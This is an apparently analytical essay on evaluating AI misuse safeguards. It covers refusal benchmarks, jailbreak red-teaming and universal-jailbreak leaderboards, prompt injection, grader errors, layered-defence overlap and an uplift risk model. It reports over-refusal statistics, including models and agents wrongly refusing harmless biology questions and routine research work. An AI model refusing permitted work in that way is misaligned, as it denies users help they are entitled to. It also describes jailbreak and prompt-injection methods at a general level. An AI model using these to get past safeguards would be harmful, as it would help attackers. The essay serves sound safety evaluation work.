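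The line between high and low risk will also move. Once a rival releases a model that can find a given kind of flaw, finding it no longer counts as high-risk under Anthropic's definition. A set of harmful cyber requests can therefore go out of date without any change to Fable 5 or its classifiers. Some misuse, such as fraud without malware, falls outside these categories, so a tester who gets the model to write a scam email hasn't shown that the cyber classifiers failed.

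### Measuring unsafe answers and wrongful refusals together

*RefusalBench: Why Refusal Rate Misranks Frontier LLMs on Biological Research Prompts* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) argues against ranking models by refusal rate. A model that refuses everything would come first by that measure, so several benchmarks pair harmful requests with harmless ones.

The most detailed published comparison in biology is *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), from the biosecurity research group SecureBio, which used 542 prompts handwritten by 15 specialists. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* explains that models should refuse to answer 249 of them for anyone, because the answers could contribute to a catastrophe. Another 149 concern research methods that someone could misuse, and models should answer those only for verified researchers. The remaining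 144 are harmless, though many come close to a dangerous subject.

The team ran each prompt ten times on each of 52 models. Unless the developer's own filter blocked the request, three other models judged whether the answer contained the substance of what the user asked for. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6% of the high-risk prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4%. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% of the harmless prompts, while most models answered more than 98%. Its mistakes were mostly on harmless questions near the boundary. It would far exceed the sample requirement's limit on false positives.

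Some developers changed their safeguards while the study was under way. Marshall and colleagues tested four models again in July 2026:

| Model | High-risk prompts refused, first run | Same prompts, 2 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |

Gemini became much safer after Google began blocking requests with a filter outside the model. The share of harmless prompts answered changed by only about two percentage points for each of the four models, so users lost very little, at least in Gemini's case.

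Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) contains the newest BioTIER scores, which cover the company's own model, Beam, and 12 other open-weight models. Meta's Muse Glimmer refused 77.1% of the high-risk prompts, Beam 64.6% and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B 61.3%. The other ten refused at most 35.9%, and all 13 answered at least 97.2% of the harmless prompts. SecureBio had measured a refusal rate of only 47.1% for GPT-OSS-120B. Reflection AI used three attempts per prompt and a different panel of judges, one of which was GPT-OSS-120B itself. A requirement that relies on a benchmark score should therefore specify the judges as well as the prompts.

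BioTIER consists of single, plain questions without jailbreaks, so it shows what a model's safeguards do when nobody is trying to get past them. The judges don't check whether an answer is correct. A low score is a clear warning, but a high score is little evidence that the safeguards would stop a novice who had 100 hours to try to get past them.

The prompts in *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the company Scale AI, are closer to an attack. Experienced red-teamers wrote 500 prompts designed to get past safeguards, each with a harmless counterpart on a similar topic. For each harmful prompt, experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether an answer would give real help. A panel of models answers these questions, and the risk score is the average share of yeses across the harmful prompts. The over-refusal score is the share of harmless prompts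 the tested model refuses. Both scores run from 0 to 100, and lower is better.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a risk score of 14.09 and an over-refusal score of 21.8, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 78.05 and 0.06. OpenAI's o1 scored 21.69 and 5.2, which suggests that developers can avoid most unsafe answers without refusing a fifth of harmless questions.

Scale AI's later *Fortress* leaderboard, which adds private prompts, lists risk scores of 20.22 for Muse Spark and 20.52 for Claude Opus 4.6 without extended reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much older model, scores 12.96. The leaderboard lists no over-refusal scores for the two newer models, so readers can't tell whether their safeguards are weaker or they have merely stopped refusing harmless requests.

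Models may also behave differently when they carry out research tasks instead of answering questions. Wintermute, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings*, gave AI agents 61 routine analyses from published research and 46 fictional projects with a concealed biological hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine work and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous projects. Many of the combinations refused legitimate work, whereas on BioTIER wrongful refusal looks like a problem with a few Claude models. A company that offers an agent therefore needs to include research tasks like these in its request sets.

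### How the requirement can fail

A request set can be too narrow for the threat. The four models that did best on BioTIER's high-risk prompts shared one weak subject, which Marshall and colleagues keep anonymous for safety. That subject accounted for 42–45% of the high-risk prompts these models wrongly answered. They answered up to 83% of the prompts on it, and most of the 52 models tested answered all of them. If novices usually get stuck at the stage that subject covers, a model with an overall score of 96% would provide very little protection. FORTRESS is also weak evidence for the biological requirement because only 30 of its 500 harmful prompts are about biology. It omits offensive cyber operations entirely.

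A developer can also test one configuration and release another. While training Beam, Reflection AI found that one stage raised refusals of harmful requests by 8.3% in relative terms and the next stage lowered them by 4.4%. A test between those stages would have overestimated the safeguards in the final version. The same can happen after release. In July, GPT-5.5 users had weaker protection than the first test had shown. SecureBio includes the configurations and the period of access in its assessment reports, so readers can at least notice a mismatch.

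Small differences between the test and the product can be acceptable if they make the test harder for the developer to pass. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, however, the tested safeguards are stronger than the real ones. The imaginary company patches jailbreaks every 24 hours in the real product, but during the test it also patches after every three successful requests. Clymer and colleagues justify the change with an expert judgement that a novice can't benefit from more than three answers a day. If a novice could use twenty, the test would overstate the protection.

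The last failure is to write the requirement after seeing the results. Beam, for example, refused 64.6% of high-risk prompts. It would easily pass a requirement to refuse more of them than most comparable open-weight models do, but fail a requirement to refuse 90%. A developer could defend either standard in advance, the first on grounds of marginal risk and the second because the answers are dangerous even if other models also supply them. But once it knows the result, it can pick whichever standard the model meets, or decide that it had only meant to stop novices. This is much harder to do unnoticed if the developer gives an outsider a dated copy of the requirement before testing and explains every later change.

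## Measuring how hard the safeguards are to get past

Once a developer has decided what its safeguards must achieve, testers try to defeat them and record how hard it was. Testers measure this difficulty in several ways, so two teams can attack the same model and publish figures that aren't comparable.

Suppose a tester attacks the public assistant with the 200 harmful requests from the sample requirement. In the first 30 hours, she gets substantial help with 4 of them, each time with a trick that works only once. She then finds a universal jailbreak. By hour 40, she has tried it on all 200 requests, and it has worked on 160. Her time costs $100 an hour, and she has spent $500 on queries by the time she finds the jailbreak.

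| Measure | Her result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 80% for the universal jailbreak | The 30 hours she needed to find it |
| Number of universal jailbreaks | 1 | How many more she would have found, and whether they would differ |
| Expert hours to find one | 30 | The 4 answers she already had |
| Dollar cost to find one | $3,500 | The same 4 answers, and whether a real attacker has her skills |
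| Curve of requests fulfilled against time | 4 by hour 30, 160 by hour 40 | What happens after hour 40 |

Only the curve can be used directly in a risk estimate. A novice needs a certain number of answers and will give up after a certain time, so an assessor can use the curve to estimate how long getting those answers would take and whether the novice would give up first. Clymer and colleagues draw one curve for each tester, add time for any safeguards tested separately, and extend the combined curve beyond the hours tested. Extending the curve is risky. For example, if this tester had stopped at hour 25, a straight line through her results would have predicted about a dozen answers by hour 100.

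The time to the first universal jailbreak is one point on the curve. An assessor can use it alone by assuming that the safeguards offer no resistance from then on. This assumption is cautious, except that it leaves out any answers the attacker got earlier. A dollar cost can serve the same purpose if it covers everything an attacker would have to pay for. An attack success rate is only useful alongside the time spent finding the attack and the number of attempts an attacker can make before a ban. The number of universal jailbreaks can't be converted into risk, because an attacker needs only one and 50 jailbreaks may all be versions of the same idea.

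### Expert hours

UK AISI's red team often reports how long it took to break a model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the team's work, Davies (2025) compared two models released six months apart. The team needed about 10 minutes to break the first and more than 7 hours to break the second, roughly a fortyfold increase. The team had still broken every model it had tried.

Davies called time "a pretty rough metric". The 10 minutes for the first model include almost no time spent searching for an attack, because the team used a public one it already knew. The team also develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defences improve, so a defence that took it seven hours to break at the end of 2025 may be stronger than one that would have taken it seven hours a year earlier.

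The time needed to break safeguards also varies a lot within a single model. One model's safeguards took about 5 hours to break for a narrow class of biological requests, but about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. Between providers, the time ranged from roughly 30 minutes to 5 hours. An assessor of the public assistant therefore needs a time measured on that product with biological requests.

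The assessor also cannot assume that a more capable model will be harder to break. In a jailbreaking competition that UK AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan, the models' scores on a science benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance. Davies attributes most of the progress to companies' deliberate investment in classifiers and safety training.

### Setting up the red team

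A red team can fail to break a model because the safeguards are strong or because the testers were unskilled, badly paid or short of information. Clymer and colleagues want testers who are at least as capable as the attackers in the requirement, so that the results overstate the risk if anything. Their imaginary company arranges this as follows:

- Skill: it hires contractors with a record of getting past safeguards and also opens a bounty programme to the public, because a more varied group will try more kinds of attack.
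- Pay: contractors receive a flat wage plus a bonus that grows with the risk they demonstrate. Bounty participants earn money only for requests they get the model to fulfil. The company drops contractors who do much worse than the others, in case they have become bored.
- Other incentives: no tester holds shares in the company or gains from the release. An employee with shares might not search very hard for a reason to delay the product.
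- Information: testers know at least as much about the safeguards as an attacker will. If the company plans to publish a description of its classifiers at launch, the testers get it beforehand.
- Resources: testers can use the internet, other AI models, published jailbreaks and a cash budget. They may word requests however they like and start with the easiest ones.

The company must also decide how testers submit answers for grading. The most realistic method is to withhold the correct answers and penalise each wrong submission, since a novice who follows a wrong instruction loses time. Clymer and colleagues choose a stricter test of the safeguards, in which testers can submit without penalty but only once every five minutes. The company could make the test stricter still by giving testers the correct answers in advance, so that they can see where the model went wrong. It may have to do this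 if the same people test the model repeatedly, because they will learn the answers anyway.

The company doesn't train its safeguards on the red team's attempts, except through the ordinary patching that will also run in the finished product. Otherwise the safeguards could become good at stopping these particular testers and remain weak against everyone else.

### Testing bans and patches separately

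Account bans slow attackers down, but in a test they also make testers spend time opening new accounts instead of looking for jailbreaks. In the main evaluation that Clymer and colleagues describe, the company therefore bans nobody. It tells testers when they would have been banned and adds a penalty to their recorded time, so they still have a reason to avoid attention. A separate red team sets the size of the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open another account. Experts then adjust for methods that testers can't legally use.

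The penalty for each ban can determine whether the safeguards pass. Suppose a tester gets 12 answers in 20 hours and would have been banned five times. If a new account takes 8 hours to obtain, her total is 60 hours. The safeguards fail, because the sample requirement is that a novice get no more than 10 answers within 100 hours. If a new account takes 20 hours, her total is 120 hours, and the same 12 answers no longer count as a failure. An assessor should ask for the result at several plausible penalties.

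Patching is hard to evaluate when testers rarely find a jailbreak, because the patching system is then hardly used during the test. Clymer and colleagues suggest making several edited versions of each jailbreak found and giving them to different testers, who try to use them while the company patches. This gives the company more cases from which to judge how quickly patches take effect. However, versions of the same jailbreak are weaker evidence of how well patching would work against one built on a different idea.

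### FAR.AI's leaderboard

Companies set up their red teams differently, which makes their results hard to compare. In July 2026 the non-profit research group FAR.AI ran the same attacks on flagship models from four developers. The technical report *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) describes the method.

The team collected 67 techniques, mostly from research papers, public code and online forums, and rewrote them because developers tend to patch prompts that circulate widely. The techniques combine in more than 100 million ways. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500. The team tried all 1,500 on each model in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

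The team tested each attack in three rounds to save money. It first tried the attack on 8 harmful requests per domain and continued only in domains where at least half succeeded. The second round used 24 new requests and the same 50% threshold. The third used the full set of 72 requests for that domain, and the team called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of them.

| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert-composed attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
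|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above about $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above about $14,200 |

The counts include any attack that was universal in at least one domain. On Grok 4.5, 6% of random attacks and 77% of expert-composed ones met that standard, although the expert had not tailored them to any model. For Gemini 3.1 Pro the rates were 2% and 46%. Both kinds of attack worked best against the same models and domains, so the expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently. Random search ranked the models well but underestimated what a skilled attacker would achieve.

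The biological results matter most for the public assistant, and they differ considerably from the totals. Random search found no universal biological jailbreak on any of the four models. Expert-composed attacks produced ten on the older Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says $58 is enough to extract harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain tested, which doesn't match the technical report's result for biology.

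The dollar figures depend on how they are calculated. The $58 is the amount spent on random attacks divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The announcement gives $24 for Grok 4.5's cyber safeguards, calculated the same way. Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost for an attacker who wants just one reliable jailbreak, checks that it works and gains little from near-copies. For Grok 4.5's cyber safeguards, that cost is $206, or $954 if the attacker tests every candidate in full, without a cheap first screening. All these estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so the ranking of the models is more reliable than the prices.

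### The Minimal Standard and the attacks it leaves out

FAR.AI published the results with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. It requires developers to have reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards that prevent any known or easily discovered version of the listed attacks from reliably getting usable help in the five domains. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro do not meet the standard.

Timm and colleagues chose a minimum because it is much easier to define than adequate protection, which would require a full model of the risk. Other companies already use the necessary defences and have described them publicly, so a developer that fails could have done better with known engineering. Passing means that a developer has matched its more careful competitors on common attacks, but the risk may still exceed a threshold because even the best safeguards in the industry might be too weak for a sufficiently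 dangerous model.

Version 1.0 covers only static attacks, which the tester prepares in advance. It leaves out adaptive attacks, in which a person or program watches how the model responds and keeps changing the attack until it works. Adaptive attacks need many queries to the live model, and FAR.AI couldn't afford to run them for every combination of attack, request and model. FAR.AI plans to add them later.

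The omission matters most for the two models that did best because, as Timm and colleagues acknowledge, adaptive attacks can be especially effective where static ones have stopped working. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated adaptive method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker with the money and patience of the well-resourced group in the previous section would be unlikely to use only prepared prompts.

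### What zero jailbreaks show

None of the 1,000 random attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol was universal. If a share *p* of the attacks FAR.AI could have drawn were universal, the chance that 1,000 independent draws would include none of them is (1 − *p*)^1000, which is about 5% when *p* is 0.3%. The test therefore puts a 95% upper bound of about 0.3% on the share of universal attacks. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately this bound, so 100 trials without a success would give a looser bound of about 3%.

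FAR.AI's techniques combine in more than 100 million ways, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000, so the test does not rule out hundreds of thousands of universal jailbreaks among the kind of attacks it sampled. At that rate, an attacker who drew at random would need several hundred tries, on average, to find one. The $14,200 figure is a lower bound based on the same reasoning, and it would rise if FAR.AI searched for longer and still found nothing.

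The bound applies only to attacks drawn in the same way. It doesn't cover adaptive attacks, or even the 500 that the expert composed, because one person's choices aren't a random sample of what experts might try. It also requires independent trials. A developer that tried 1,000 slight rewordings of one failed attack would learn little more than that this attack fails.

FAR.AI's count of universal jailbreaks would also exclude an attack that worked on 60% of biological requests. Yet the same success rate on the sample requirement's 200 requests would produce 120 answers, twelve times the permitted number. Safeguards could therefore fail the requirement badly even if the count were zero.

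### Universal cyber jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol

UK AISI tested GPT-5.6 before its release on 9 July 2026, a few days before FAR.AI's test. According to *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, an article by the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI disclosed in its system card that the institute had found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing and had developed some of them within hours. The jailbreaks worked through long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and they didn't seem to make the model less capable. OpenAI reported that it had reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks. By late November, the institute had not posted about these tests on its blog, so outsiders have to rely largely on OpenAI's account.

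The same contrast appears with the previous model, GPT-5.5. The Decoder reported that UK AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from checking the final version. FAR.AI later found no universal jailbreak on the model.

These results are compatible. UK AISI's experts look for new attacks and can learn from each failure, while FAR.AI ran a fixed list of attacks. UK AISI also used long tasks in which the model acts as an agent with tools, whereas FAR.AI sent messages and scored the replies. OpenAI may also have fixed some of the vulnerabilities before FAR.AI ran its tests. For the risk from skilled attackers, I would give more weight to UK AISI's findings, because one working attack shows that the safeguards can be bypassed, however many other attacks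 fail.

OpenAI thinks universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model and aims to make them slow and laborious to find. Before releasing GPT-5.6, it used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search for them automatically. That figure measures the company's effort, but an assessor would also need to know what the search found and how quickly.

### When the grader is wrong

FAR.AI's test produced too many answers for people to read, so another AI model graded them. The model scored each answer on how fully it complied, how relevant it was and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. An answer had to pass all three to count as a success.

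To check the grader, members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 answers by hand. The grader wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers and missed 23.6% of the harmful ones. In a blind second review of the 84 answers on which the grader and the labellers disagreed, reviewers reversed 18 of the human labels.

Timm and colleagues conclude that the test may have found more jailbreaks than it counted, but that the ranking of the models holds. The undercount could be large, because FAR.AI calls an attack universal only if its measured success rate reaches 75%, and every success the grader misses lowers that rate. If an attack works on 90% of requests and the grader misses 23.6% of its successes, its measured rate is 0.90 × 0.764, or about 69%, so FAR.AI would not call it universal.

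Biology had the worst miss rate, at 33%. If the misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on every biological request would score only 67%. The misses can't be spread quite that evenly, since the test found ten universal biological jailbreaks on Grok 4.3. But finding none on the other models is weaker evidence that their safeguards are strong than it looks.

The grader's miss rate is unknown for the best-defended models. The checkers read 100 answers each from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and after the second look, neither set contained any true jailbreaks for the grader to catch or miss. A developer in this position could have people read every answer that comes close to passing, or mix known harmful answers in with the ones being graded and count how many the grader catches.

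A grader can also count harmful-looking nonsense as a success. FAR.AI's grader didn't check whether the instructions were correct, so its results measure whether the safeguards failed, not how much an attacker would gain. Timm and colleagues cite recent research suggesting that jailbreaks reduce the quality of a model's answers less as models improve, so a developer shouldn't rely on jailbroken models giving bad answers.

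### Repeated attempts

An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts. If each try has an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 tries and a 92% chance in 50. The International AI Safety Report found success rates of about 50% when attackers had ten attempts at prompt injection, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (2025).

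In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the AI will read while working for a user. Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in December 2026 with 17 benchmarks, includes tests of this attack. iAfrica reported that attackers with up to 15 tries succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a success rate of 64.7% against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

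These figures measure how well a model protects its user from outsiders, whereas the sample requirement is about users who are themselves the attackers. A developer can do well on one and badly on the other, so Gemini 4 Argon's low rate doesn't show that Google has fixed the weaknesses FAR.AI found in Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tracker's other finding, that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, is more relevant to the public assistant. Asking each question only once would not reveal this weakness.

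### Whether the layers fail together

The benefit of layering depends on the safeguards failing independently, and even a partial overlap in their failures can remove most of it. If the assistant's refusals, classifiers and monitors each miss 10% of harmful requests independently, 0.1% of those requests get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But suppose the classifiers miss half of the requests that the refusals missed, and the monitors miss 80% of the requests that got past both. Then 4% get through (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8), forty times as many.

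OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 contains figures that allow a rough check. The company measured how often its monitoring system caught high-risk cases from the user's prompt, from the model's answer and overall. If a case counts as caught overall when either check catches it, the misses compare as follows:

| Share of high-risk cases missed | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| By the check on prompts | 12.3% | 25.1% |
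| By the check on answers | 10.3% | 20.2% |
| By both, if their failures were independent | 1.3% | 5.1% |
| By the system as a whole | 5.2% | 19.4% |

In both domains the system missed about four times as much as it would have if its two checks failed independently. In cybersecurity the two checks together did barely better than the check on answers alone. OpenAI chose difficult cases for this evaluation, and some may be hard for any check to catch, so the overlap in what the two checks miss could be smaller in everyday use.

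OpenAI trains its models' biological refusals separately from its classifiers so that they are less likely to fail together. This helps against ordinary misuse, but attackers look for the difficult cases and can still design a prompt to defeat each layer in turn. Help Net Security describes tests in which layered protections failed under attacks of this kind.

A developer can directly measure how much the safeguards' failures overlap. It keeps every request that got past the refusals during red-teaming, runs the classifiers on only those requests, and then gives the monitors only what the classifiers missed. If the classifiers miss 10% of all harmful requests but 50% of those that got past the refusals, the developer should use 50% in its calculation.

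## Converting test results into an estimate of risk

A red team might report that an attacker needs eight hours to get each harmful answer out of the public assistant. The risk threshold uses other units, such as expected deaths per year, so developers need to estimate how much an eight-hour delay reduces that risk. Clymer and colleagues do this with a calculation they call an uplift model. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that if developers know how a measure of safeguard strength relates to risk, they can set a pass mark for that measure.

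The calculation models safeguards as taking up an attacker's time. An attacker who spends half of every week looking for jailbreaks has only the other half to work on the weapon, and may give up before finishing it.

### The uplift model

The yearly risk is the number of attempts, times the damage from each success, times the average chance of success:

> *R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

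- *a* is the expected number of attempts per year, counting only those that last more than two weeks.
- *D* is the expected damage per successful attempt, in deaths or money.
- *t* is the time an attacker puts into an attempt.
- *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers persist: many may stop after a month and a few after a year.
- *p*(*t*) is the chance that an attacker who spends time *t* succeeds.

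The integral averages the chance of success across attempt lengths, weighting each length by the share of attackers who persist that long.

An assessor runs the calculation with three versions of *p*: *p*_none for a world without the assistant, *p*_pre for the assistant without safeguards, and *p*_post for the assistant with them. The uplift is the risk with the guarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant. (The published formula for the no-assistant case prints *p*_pre, evidently by mistake for *p*_none.)

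The red team's results come in through *p*_post:

> *p*_post(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_pre(*r*/*Q*)

Here *r* is the number of harmful requests the attacker has made so far, and *Q* is the number an attacker makes per month with the unguarded assistant, so *r*/*Q* is how many months those requests would take without safeguards. *E*(*r*) is the total extra time needed to get *r* requests past the safeguards, which the developer reads off the red team's curves. This extra time varies between attackers, so the full calculation uses a distribution instead of a single value.

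Suppose an attacker makes 20 requests to an unguarded assistant in a working month of 160 hours, and safeguards would add 8 hours to each request. The 20 requests would then take an extra 160 hours, so the attacker would have the same chance of success after two months with the guarded assistant as after one month with the unguarded one.

### A worked example

Suppose there are five attempts a year, each success kills 10,000 people, and evading the safeguards doubles the time needed, as above. All the numbers are invented.

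| How long the attacker persists | Share of attackers | Success with no assistant | With the unguarded assistant | With the guarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 months | 30% | 0.2% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 12 months | 10% | 1% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Weighted average | | 0.172% | 0.86% | 0.37% |
| Expected deaths a year | | 86 | 430 | 185 |

In the last column, an attacker who persists for 12 months gets only as far as they would have in 6 months with the unguarded assistant, and the example puts their chance of success at 2.5%. The weighted average is (0.6 × 0.05%) + (0.3 × 0.3%) + (0.1 × 2.5%) = 0.37%, and 5 × 10,000 × 0.0037 = 185.

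The unguarded assistant adds 430 − 86 = 344 expected deaths a year, and the guarded one adds 185 − 86 = 99. If the limit is 100, the company may release the guarded assistant. With six attempts a year instead of five, the guarded assistant adds about 119 expected deaths and exceeds the limit. It also exceeds the limit if 12% of attackers, rather than 10%, persist for a year, with the extra 2% coming from those who would have stopped after a month. It then adds about 114 expected deaths, because three-quarters of the original 99 came from the most persistent tenth of attackers.

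The same method works for a limit on probability, such as the draft threshold of 1 in 1,000. The assessor leaves out *D* and gets 5 × (0.37% − 0.172%), or about 1 in 100 a year. The assistant that barely met the limit on expected deaths would exceed the draft threshold about tenfold.

The example also assumes that each request takes the attacker extra time. However, the tester in the previous section found a universal jailbreak and had 160 answers by hour 40. An attacker who did the same would spend about 40 hours in total on evasion, a quarter of a working month, no matter how many requests followed. That would be a small delay for someone who persisted for a year. Unless the company patches the jailbreak, linear interpolation between the success rates above gives an uplift of more than 300, nearly as much as with no safeguards.

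### Which way the assumptions err

Clymer and colleagues make six assumptions and acknowledge that some are false. They argue that a developer can make all six conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. Most need this adjustment because, as stated, they tend to make the estimate too low.

1. **An attempt takes at least two weeks.** The count leaves out anyone who could succeed faster, so the estimate is too low. The error grows as assistants get better at shortening the work.
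2. **The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly.** An assistant that makes a weapon look achievable may attract people who would never have tried. If it raised the number of attempts from five to six, while the number without it stayed at five, the uplift would be 222 − 86 = 136. Fear of being reported to the police could push the number down instead.
3. **Attempts are independent.** Attackers can share jailbreaks and learn from each other's mistakes, which makes the estimate too low. In the other direction, one failed attempt may alert the authorities to the next. Even if the average is right, linked attempts make several attacks in the same year more likely, and a figure for expected deaths doesn't reveal this.
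4. **The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes.** It could also make an attack deadlier, cheaper or harder to detect, or encourage an attacker to keep going. All of these would make the estimate too low. But monitoring can lead to an arrest, which prevents far more harm than the lost hours suggest, and leaving that out makes the estimate too high.
5. **Attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards.** A sensible attacker would look up the best-guarded answers elsewhere and use the assistant for the rest, so the estimate is too low. With strong safeguards, the formula can also err the other way. If evasion tripled the time needed in the example, a three-month attacker would have a 0.1% chance of success with the guarded assistant and 0.2% with none. That attacker would simply stop using it, so an assessor shouldn't let *p*_post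 fall below *p*_none.
6. **Attackers make a fixed number of requests per day and would not benefit from more.** Someone with a fresh universal jailbreak might collect hundreds of useful answers in an afternoon, before the company patches it. The estimate is then too low.

For the sixth assumption, Clymer and colleagues recommend setting the number of requests, *Q*, at an upper bound. This accounts for attackers who benefit from many answers, but it also makes the safeguards look stronger in their equation. If attackers need only 10 requests a month instead of 20, the safeguards in the example add half a month to each month of work, not a full month. An assessor should therefore try a low value of *Q* as well as a high one.

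### Where the inputs come from

Only *E*(*r*) comes from testing the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues would survey threat experts to estimate the number of attempts, the damage, the attackers' persistence and the chance of success without an assistant. The experts would also estimate *p*_pre and *Q*, with help from the results of dangerous-capability tests. The risk estimate could therefore depend mostly on survey answers, even after months of red-teaming.

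The experts also need to give separate answers for different attackers, because a single average success rate would hide the differences between them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of threats and defences, distinguishes lone actors, organised groups, insiders and states. Lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, but their limited practical skill still holds them back. A group can pool its members' skills and put the same information to better use. Insiders can bypass identity checks and monitoring, so their evasion time may be close to zero. States gain less in relative terms because they can already do so much, but a modest improvement could still matter more in absolute terms.

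### What uplift trials have found

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Both groups worked without guidance for eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence.

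Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Of the 22 steps that the team tracked, 21 were reached by more of the AI group than the internet group. After the trial, the team pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have moderately reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

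So few participants completed the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI gave no help. Participants also had an easier job than a real attacker in some ways, because they didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project. But many may have used the AI badly, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for it to analyse. The models date from summer 2025 and are several generations old.

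Before the trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The first figure was nearly twice the actual result and the second about five times. People like these would supply *p*_none and *p*_pre. In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's authors reports that several people lowered their risk estimates somewhat after seeing the result, but warns that such trials may understate real-world effects because users need time to learn how to use a new model and outsiders need time to build tools around it.

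The effect looks much larger for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some with up to 13 hours to solve them. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four problem sets with expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting all the help available.

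An assessor could take the multiplier for the worked example from either study. Hong and colleagues' pooled analysis gave a multiplier of 1.32 for the core laboratory tasks, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The table multiplies the 86 deaths expected without the assistant by each figure.

| Source of the multiplier | Success with AI, relative to success without | Expected deaths added by the unguarded assistant |
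|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, low end | 0.69 | −27 |
| Same study, central estimate | 1.32 | 28 |
| Same study, high end | 2.35 | 116 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 4.16 | 272 |
| The invented example | 5 | 344 |

The assistant would meet the limit of 100 without any safeguards under the central laboratory estimate, but would far exceed it under the computer-based one. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against directly comparing uplift figures from such different studies, and accuracy on a set of problems is not the same as success with a weapon. But the laboratory trial alone doesn't establish whether the assistant is within the limit.

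*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a newer and larger study from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, tested only planning. In it, 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some participants had a search engine, some had an unreleased model, and some wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones had involved the model. The team found material uplift only for radiological weapons. It then changed the model's training and filters, and in a second test the model no longer exceeded the study's thresholds.

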